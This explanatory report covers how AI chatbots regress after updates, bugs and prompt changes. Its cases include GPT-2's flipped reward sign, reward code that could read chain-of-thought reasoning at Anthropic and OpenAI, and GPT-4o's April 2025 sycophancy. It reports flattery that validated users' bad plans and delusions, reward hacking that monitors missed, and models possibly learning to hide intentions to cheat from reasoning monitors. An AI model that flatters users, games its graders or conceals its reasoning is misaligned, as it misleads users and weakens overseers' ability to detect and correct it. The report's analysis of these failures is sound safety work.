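# Model behavior failures introduced by updates, bugs and prompt changes

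## What makes up a deployed model and how each part is changed

Companies that run AI chatbots change them constantly, and occasionally a change makes the chatbot worse. In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and egged them on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. A few months later, users complained that Anthropic's model, Claude, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces those faults to the software and servers that run the model, not to training. Claude's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, had not changed.

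Both episodes were regressions, which are cases where a developer's change makes a model behave worse. The term excludes attacks and misuse by outsiders. One fault was inside the model and the other outside it, but a user could hardly have known that from the screen. Following a single message through the system makes the difference clear.

### From a message to a reply

When someone types "What is the capital of France?" into a chat product, the request may first go to a router, which is software that selects the model or server to handle it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, including how often users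 switched models by hand, so the router also changed over time. When a user hit a usage limit, a smaller "mini" model took over.

OpenAI has since handed much of this choice to users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in October 2026 people on the Plus and Pro plans picked their own thinking level, and the fast "Instant" setting no longer moved hard questions up to a higher one. ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. A menu label can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. "Latest" meant GPT-6 in the October version of the help page, but in the late November version it meant GPT-6.2 for users who had received the update. In its guide for business and university customers, OpenAI warns that the model behind "Instant" can change as newer ones arrive.

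Next, the product assembles the text that the model will work from. The system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer, comes first, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation and then the new question. Sample code in OpenAI's *Advanced usage* shows instructions and example exchanges sent as one list, all of which counts toward the length of the request. The context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* likens to a working memory, limits that length. Some products also insert notes saved from a user's past chats, a feature usually sold as "memory". OpenAI found cases where memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

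Coding tools add another layer called the harness, which is the program around a model that supplies its tools, context and settings. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, the harness normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that later steps can build on it. It also sends the model a default reasoning effort. Changing either of these changes the model's answers, even though its weights stay the same.

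Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough guide for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. In an example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!".

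Now the weights come in. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of them. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the version that includes temperature, a setting for how random the output should be:

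p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the score of token v, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In an invented example, the first word of the reply has only three candidates: "Paris" with a score of 4, "The" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At 0.5, "Paris" rises to 98%. At 2, it falls to 63% and "Lyon" rises to 14%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

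At this point the model outputs a full set of probabilities, and Aboulalaâ stresses that picking a word from them is a separate step. A fault in that step can cause a regression in the text even when the model is fine.

Temperature alone never rules a token out. Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each keep a little probability, which adds up. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributed degenerate text to this "unreliable tail" and introduced top-p sampling as the remedy. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p at 0.95 in the example above, "Paris" and "The" together pass the threshold, so the software drops "Lyon" and rescales the other two to 88% and 12%. Anthropic typically sets the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999, which removes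 only the least likely tokens.

Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail of implausible tokens holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token reply is almost certain to contain at least one of them, and says that this token then derails the rest of the reply. The arithmetic is right, but the claim about derailing seems overstated for current systems. Anthropic reports that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which was part of the reason its tests missed the bugs of 2025.

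The software then draws one token at random according to the adjusted probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats the computation for each new token until the model produces an end marker. Before the visible answer starts, reasoning models also generate many tokens that the user never sees.

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question because of the random draw. Anthropic warns that this can happen even at a temperature of zero. One strange reply is therefore weak evidence of a regression.

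### How training sets the probabilities

Sampling uses the probabilities that the weights produce, and training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It gains knowledge this way but learns little about how to respond to users. In the self-published handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that such a model, given the question about France, may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions often appear in lists.

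Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and behaves. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects good answers, written by people or by existing models, and adjusts the weights so that each token of those answers becomes more probable. The model learns the form of a helpful reply. Verma argues that this method can't easily teach the model to judge situations that no example covers, or to perform better than whoever wrote the examples.

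In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is given a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from a program that checks whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, or it can come from people. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method for using human judgments, in which people label which answers they prefer, the developer trains a second model (a reward model) on those labels, and the reward model's scores are then used to train the language model.

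OpenAI trains ChatGPT using many signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves, so a developer can change a model's character by adjusting the weighting, without changing the training code.

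A reward signal is always a stand-in for what the developer wants, and training exploits any gap between the two. Verma notes that a reward model can mistakenly reward flattery and padding. A checking program avoids this problem but may check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's own runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma worked with small models on a handful of chips, so the size of that drop is no guide to commercial systems, but they could fail in the same way, with the model getting worse while its training score holds steady.

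When training goes wrong, the damage is spread through the weights. To remove a tendency to flatter, a developer has to restore older weights or train again, whereas it can simply delete a bad sentence from a prompt.

### Six layers and their faults

Companies seldom publish who holds permission to change what, so the entries on that point describe the usual arrangement.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast a change takes effect | Reversible at once? | What a fault typically looks like |
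|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The developer's training engineers | After a training run and the release of new weights | No. Older weights can return, but a corrected model needs new training | A model that has learned the wrong goal, wherever it runs |
| Reward signals and data | Training researchers; indirectly the people whose ratings feed the signals | After a training run and the release of new weights | No. Older weights can return, but a corrected model needs new training | Fluent answers with a changed manner, such as flattery |
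| Serving stack (hardware and software that run the model) | Infrastructure engineers; indirectly the makers of chips and compilers | As soon as servers run the new code, often one platform at a time | Usually, once engineers know which change is at fault | Stray foreign characters, broken code or weak answers, on some requests only |
| System prompt | The developer's product staff; API customers write their own | Within minutes or hours of the edit | Yes | A sudden change of tone, length or opinion in one product |
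| Harness settings | Product engineers; users can override some | When a default changes or a new version of the program ships | Yes for a setting; faulty code needs a new version | Forgetfulness, repetition, shallow answers |
| Router | Infrastructure and product engineers; users, where a menu lets them choose | At once for a fixed rule; gradually if the router is in continuous training | Usually | Uneven quality under a single product name |

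A quick change to one layer can limit a problem while a slower layer is being fixed. When OpenAI recognized the trouble with GPT-4o, it edited the system prompt late the same night, which softened the worst of the behavior. The full rollback to the previous version began the next day and took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the swap. The speed of prompt edits is also a risk, because a bad edit spreads just as quickly.

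The products in which a fault appears are often the best clue to which layer caused it. Bad weights cause trouble in every product that uses them. When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, Anthropic confirmed that its API, through which other companies' software calls the model directly, was unaffected, which pointed to the harness. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, also concluded that the models were not to blame, but he was summarizing Anthropic's account, so this is not independent confirmation.

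Users rarely have such clues. Fortune (2025) reported that after the GPT-5 launch, many people assumed GPT-5 was a single model, when a router was choosing among several. Someone who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether the system lacked a strong model or the router had not chosen it.

Cases can be compared by detection lag and exposure time. Detection lag is the time from when a faulty change goes live until the developer recognizes the fault, and exposure time is the time until the developer fixes or reverses it. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and finished the rollback around Tuesday, so the detection lag was about three days and the exposure time about five. Claude's first bug of 2025 went live on 5 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September but didn't finish rolling it out across its own platform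 until 16 September, so some users may have been exposed for six weeks.

The detection lag ends when the developer recognizes the problem, which may be well after users notice it. Complaints about Claude began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell them apart from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month.

### Four kinds of case

Faults in the same layer can have different causes, and sometimes the cause is a bug. In March 2026, Anthropic meant Claude Code to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the code kept discarding it at every turn for the rest of the session.

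A deliberate change with unforeseen effects differs from a bug because the software may do exactly what its developers asked. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its text short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but coding quality suffered. The GPT-4o update is another example. In both cases, checking the code for errors would not have helped, and someone had to think to measure what got worse.

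A person with access can also change the prompt without approval. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said this had happened in May 2025, when its chatbot Grok began pushing a political claim in unrelated conversations. Better tests of the model only partly address this problem, because the failure lies in who could edit the prompt.

The remaining category is deliberate changes that users were not told about, and its boundary is blurry. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing free users' harder questions to its stronger reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that Wired spotted the change in the release notes, so OpenAI did disclose it, but where few affected users would look. The GPT-4o update is also a borderline case, because OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. By contrast, when Anthropic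 lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, it explained the decision in a dialog inside the product, though users still disliked the result.

When a model seems to get worse, users probably suspect an undisclosed change most often, and outsiders can't easily rule one out. Anthropic responded to this suspicion in 2025, writing that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed account of three bugs makes that believable for that episode, but outsiders have only the company's word that this is its general policy.

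## Bugs in training code that reverse or corrupt the objective

A mistake in training code can teach a model the opposite of what its developer wanted. The clearest published case dates from 2019, when a team at OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a cheerful tone. One run produced a model that wrote only sexually explicit text, even after innocent openings. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the episode in one paragraph. The team's blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2019), uses nearly the same wording, so the two count as one source.

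### The night GPT-2 learned the wrong lesson

The team used an early form of the reinforcement learning now used to train chatbots. GPT-2 received an excerpt from a book and generated 24 more tokens. People hired through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, compared four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The team used their choices to train the reward model that scored GPT-2's output. When the code was correct, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time after only 5,000 comparisons.

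The labelers also had to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative and never choose them, however cheerful they were. The reward model therefore gave such text its lowest scores.

Then someone refactored the code, reorganizing it without intending to change what it did, and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, turning high scores into low ones. According to Ziegler and colleagues, that alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, the term that keeps a model close to the one it started from. The model still wrote natural English, but training now pushed it toward whatever the labelers liked least, and it quickly arrived at the explicit material. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

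The team was asleep when this happened and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. This was a research experiment and OpenAI never deployed the faulty model, so the damage was a wasted run.

The team suggested an Andon cord, like the one workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the assembly line, so that any labeler could have halted the training. This would work only if labelers saw fresh output during a run, as they did in the version of the method that collected labels continuously. OpenAI says the delay between generating a sample and getting its label back was usually about 30 minutes. Without a cord, careful labeling would have made things worse, because each new label marking explicit text as bad would have helped the reward model recognize bad text more accurately, and the flipped sign would have rewarded the language model for producing it.

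### Why the text stayed fluent

The objective in the paper shows how the two signs interact. For a prompt x and a continuation y, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, ρ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty's weight. If π makes a continuation more likely than ρ did, the logarithm is positive and the penalty lowers the total. Averaged over π's outputs, the logarithm equals the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

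The labelers judged only mood, so the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model without the penalty, using an automatic classifier of positive reviews in place of human labels, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier presumably scored these highly because the words are positive.

With the penalty in place, the best possible model has a simple form:

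π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

Training multiplies the old probability of each continuation by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This distribution, π\*, is ideal because the average of R equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the average is highest when π equals π\*.

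In an invented example, there are just three possible continuations and β is 0.5.

| Continuation | Probability before training | Score | After correct training | After training with the score inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 60% | 1 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Neutral | 39% | 0 | 8% | 1.3% |
| Explicit | 1% | −4 | less than 0.0001% | 98.4% |

Inverting the scores turns −4 into +4, so the multiplier for the explicit continuation becomes exp(4 / 0.5), or about 2,981, enough to lift a 1% outcome above everything else. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the explicit sentence is ordinary English that the old model would occasionally have written.

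There are four ways to set the two signs, and only one of them matches what happened to GPT-2.

| Score | Departure from the old model | What training favors |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Penalized | Fluent text that people like (the intended objective) |
| Inverted | Penalized | Fluent text that people like least |
| Rewarded | Rewarded | Gibberish |
| Inverted | Rewarded | Gibberish |

Gibberish comes out ahead in the last two rows because the bonus for it is so large. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. For a random string of 24 of them, the negative logarithm of the old model's probability averages at least 260. If β is 0.5 and the penalty has become a bonus, a model that always produced such a string would gain about 130 points, far more than the few points over which the scores range.

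The published account is ambiguous about which signs flipped. Reversing r and the penalty in the formula above would give the fourth row, which contradicts the fluent text that the team saw. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. Reversing R reverses both terms and produces gibberish, which the paper describes as the usual result of a flipped reward. Reversing the penalty a second time restores it and leaves only the score inverted, which is the second row. This is a reconstruction, since neither the paper nor the blog post includes the faulty code, but it's hard to find another that fits.

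A KL penalty also lets a model change more than one might expect. In the main experiments on cheerful text, the software adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence when calculated with natural logarithms). If a model produces only outputs from a set that had probability q under the original model, its divergence is at least −log q. Ten nats are therefore enough for a model to write only a kind of text that the original model produced once in 22,000 attempts. The automatic adjustment could not have repaired a wrong sign, since each step only multiplied β by a number between 0.98 and 1.02.

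### Errors that leave the training curve looking normal

That model's failure would have been obvious to anyone who read a page of its output, but other bugs are much harder to notice. The run continues, the loss (the error measure that training is meant to reduce) falls as expected, and the finished model is somewhat worse than it should be, with nothing to compare it against.

One such error comes from gradient accumulation, a technique for training on a batch of text too large for a chip's memory. The software splits the batch into pieces, calculates how the weights should change for each piece, and adds up the results. The loss should be an average over every token in the batch. If the code averages the loss within each piece and then averages the results, tokens in short pieces count too much.

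Suppose one piece of a batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average over all 100 tokens is 1.2, but the faulty code averages the two averages and gets 2. Each token in the short piece therefore counts five times as much as it should, and each token in the long piece counts a little over half as much as it should. Training still works, because every token still moves the model's weights in a sensible direction. Widely used open-source training software had an error of this kind until October 2024.

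A bug in the training of SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, involved random seeds, the numbers software uses to generate random values. Large models are split across several chips, and each chip starts by filling its share of the weights with random values. If all the chips use the same seed, their starting values match instead of being independent. The model then begins with less variety than its size suggests, but it can still learn, so the loss still falls.

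Errors can also enter reinforcement learning because developers often use one program to generate the model's answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Even when both load the same weights, small differences in rounding and in the order of calculations can give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two programs. The answers then come from a slightly different distribution than the one the training program computes, which violates an assumption of the usual update formula.

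The standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by a ratio:

w(y) = π_train(y) / π_sample(y)

If the sampling program gives an answer a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.40, the answer is sampled too often, so its influence is multiplied by a ratio of 0.8. On average this cancels the mismatch exactly, because π_sample × (π_train / π_sample) = π_train. But the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the training program's probability is 1% higher at each of 500 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is about 145, and if it is 1% lower, the ratio is about 0.007. A few answers can then dominate an update. In 2025, researchers proposed capping the ratio, which introduces a little systematic error but makes training much steadier.

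Silent errors are hard to spot partly because healthy runs vary so much. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same settings but different random seeds sometimes drifted very different distances from the original model. In one of their summarization tests, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which the team attributed mostly to noise. If doubling the data can appear to make a model worse, a bug that lowers performance by a few percent will not stand out. Label quality also slipped at times, and the team often found out only after a run was over.

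More direct checks monitor the training run itself. TrainCheck, a tool presented at the OSDI computing conference in 2025, infers rules that correct training runs follow, such as that copies of the same weights on different chips should stay identical. It raises an alarm when a new run breaks one. This kind of check is suited to faults in the training system, but seems less suited to code that calculates correctly using information it should never have received.

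### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought, and safety testers read it for signs that the model intends to cheat or deceive. This is only useful if the model has no incentive to hide those signs. If a grader marks a model down for writing "I'll fake this test result", the model may learn not to fake results, but it may instead learn to fake them without writing so. Many developers therefore try to keep the reasoning from affecting the reward, but two of the largest AI companies have accidentally let it do so.

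In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error occurred only in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

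The formula from the GPT-2 paper shows what such an error could do, though nothing suggests that Anthropic's training takes exactly that form. Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in two attempts but mentions it in its reasoning in only one. A grader that looks only at the result gives both the same score. If the grader also reads the reasoning and takes off one point for the admission, then with β at 0.5 the share of these attempts that admit the shortcut falls from half to about 12%, while the shortcut stays as common as before and becomes harder to detect.

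Anthropic does not know whether anything like this happened, but considers some effect plausible on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. In one test, replacing the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, which is decent evidence that the model wasn't hiding a code in its choice of words. The test provides little evidence about whether the model leaves things out, which is the more likely result of grading the reasoning.

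Whether the exposure mattered is disputed. A commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critical post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argued that it probably didn't. The affected tasks have results that a program can check, so the code would not need to use the reasoning even if it had access to it. A reply pointed out that graders often do more than check results and could well penalize a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's account partly supports the reply. According to that account, the reward code included preference models in some cases, and the error would have put some training pressure on the reasoning.

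The post mainly objects that a separate error had already exposed reasoning during the training of Opus 4.6, in fewer than 0.01% of samples by the post's figure, mostly near the end of training. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after that error. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on readable reasoning, so the lapse may not be typical of how carefully the company handles its main safeguards.

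The same post praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem, but OpenAI then disclosed that it had not. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined that disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood had seen an early draft of the disclosure, and OpenAI added information in response to its questions. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and during part of the training of several models, they could also read those models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts.

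OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small because seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a separate measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that measure unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking's training.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. He still worried about rare events. If a model admitted to a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the overall scores and the general measure of openness would barely change. Yet the model could learn to stop making the statements that safety researchers most want to see. The reviewer mistakenly put the share of attempts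 involved at 1.5 in 10,000, which makes the scenario look somewhat more threatening than it should; 0.1% of the affected 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. He thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such statements.

That judgment also depends on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer wrote that the disclosure would not convince a reader who assumed the company had picked its evidence to look good.

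### What would have caught it

The critical post proposes having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives, as an easy remedy for Anthropic's larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none of them is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. At OpenAI's 1.5%, the sample would still include an affected attempt about 78% of the time. At the 0.01% rate of Anthropic's smaller error, that chance drops to about 1%, so hand inspection would almost certainly have missed it. The person reading would also need to know that the reward code isn't supposed to receive reasoning, and the post suggests that this may not have been clear to everyone.

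A test that scales better is to change only the reasoning in a transcript and see whether the score changes. The post estimates that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. The post describes its account of what went on inside Anthropic as wild speculation, so the estimate deserves some caution, but even several times that much work would be small for a company of Anthropic's size.

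Anthropic reviewed tasks for flaws before training and fixed many, though some got through. During training, automated monitors checked for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted. In Anthropic's test on a set of realistic hacks, the monitors caught about 90%. The hacks they missed included a model completing only the part of a task that would be graded, and one stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The monitors check the model's behavior, which might look normal in an affected episode because the fault is in the information available to the grader.

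OpenAI found its own error by building a system to detect graders with access to reasoning and running it over past training runs. The affected models were already in use by then. Redwood Research hopes the system will stop the error from recurring. But OpenAI trains some of its models partly on the output of earlier ones, so a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning could pass to a successor whose own training code has no bug, and rolling back the earlier model wouldn't remove the habit from the successor.

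## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how its reward signals produced flattery

As far as OpenAI has disclosed, GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 came from the reward signals engineers had chosen, not from an error in the training code.

### Five days in April

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI retrained it every few months to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. The winning version was known inside the company as HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

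OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when chief executive Sam Altman said it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints started at once. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called it genius to sell excrement on a stick and suggested investing $30,000 in the plan. More worryingly, ChatGPT praised the clear thinking and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

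Screenshots like these can't show how often the model behaved this way, but OpenAI confirmed the general pattern. It wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the update was a failure. They edited the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

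The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. It kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". In March, he and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

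The April update therefore seems to have sharply worsened an existing tendency. HH was live for about five days, but a milder form of the same fault remained in the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The New York Times investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Because HH was live so briefly, it's unclear how many of these crises, if any, it contributed to.

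### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI explained the failure twice within a few days. In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It didn't explain how it had used the feedback in training or tested the update. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* called the post "relatively thin". Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, gave much the same account as the post in a Reddit Q&A.

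The second post, on 2 May, was far more detailed, and Willison compared it to a good outage postmortem. OpenAI explained that it tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

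OpenAI's two posts are slightly inconsistent about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In the first, OpenAI described using it to train its models generally, but in the second, OpenAI described it as an addition in this update. Willison was surprised that it seemed to be new, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Perhaps earlier training used them in some other way.

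OpenAI employees gave the New York Times a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The company was more cautious. It called its account an early assessment and wrote only that each change may have played a part. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappeared. OpenAI's posts don't report such a test, give the weights of the signals, or define the primary signal.

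### How a small weight reverses a ranking

An invented example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. Both are fluent and well informed, so the primary signal scores them similarly, at 0.80 for the candid answer and 0.75 for the flattering one. User approval averages 0.40 for the candid answer and 0.90 for the flattering one. The developer is considering two changes, each of which would move 6% of the total weight from the primary signal to approval.

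The last column of the table uses the formula from the GPT-2 work, in which training multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(r/β). It assumes that the model is equally likely to give either answer before training and that β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.02.

| Changes made | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.800 | 0.750 | 8% |
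| Either one alone | 0.776 | 0.759 | 30% |
| Both | 0.752 | 0.768 | 69% |

The candid answer still earns the higher reward with either change alone, but the flattering answer does with both, even though the primary signal keeps 88% of the weight. The ranking reverses once approval has about 9% of the weight, because the two answers differ ten times as much in approval as in the primary signal. Flattery also becomes much more common with just one of the changes, so testing them separately could have revealed a problem, but only if the tests measured flattery.

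Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If a share p of the model's answers agreed with the user before training, that share changes by

p(1 − p) (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m_correct is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases when m_agree is larger than m_correct. Since these are averages of exponentials, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. Strong training can therefore increase agreement even when the answers that correct the user have a higher average reward.

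The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer. In the example above, a model that originally flattered 1% of the time would reach only about 2% after both changes. The same reward has a far larger effect on a model that already often gives both candid and flattering answers, and GPT-4o seems to have been such a model.

### Why the checks passed

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch, including offline evaluations of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. According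 to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version, HH. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. The users liked HH, and four employees told the New York Times that they were also more likely to come back daily. But the test was close to circular as a check on the new reward signal, because training had pushed the model toward answers that people approve of and the test measured whether people approved.

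As the remaining check, experienced staff talked with the model before launch, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to let such concerns block a launch.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. If the employees are right, OpenAI's specialists had identified the problem before launch, and its postmortem described the warning as vaguer than it was.

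### Whether people reward agreement

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users' ratings can favor agreement. The closest published evidence on thumbs-up data comes from Meta, which builds AI chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, and concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users usually pressed the button at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, and the Meta team links this habit to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported. Users also tended to press it after a concrete answer but not after a clarifying question, so the predictor scored wordy replies above questions.

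If that's right, training can reward flattery even when no user wants it. A user may be grateful for a useful answer several messages earlier, while training reinforces the compliments in the latest message. Nie and colleagues give no figures for this effect, and people may talk to a fictional character differently from how they talk to ChatGPT. The findings make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but don't show how large the effect was.

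Meta also had a failed update, the twelfth version of its model. A reward model trained on user conversations rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long A/B test, a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The test caught the problem because the model had become worse at what the test measured. HH had the opposite result, with people coming back to it more often.

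*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, took samples from three datasets in which people choose between two or more answers, known as preference data, and used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. The study also graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement, which many earlier studies had not done.

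People's preference for agreement was modest. In an Anthropic dataset where crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers from competing models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries to study diverse values. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

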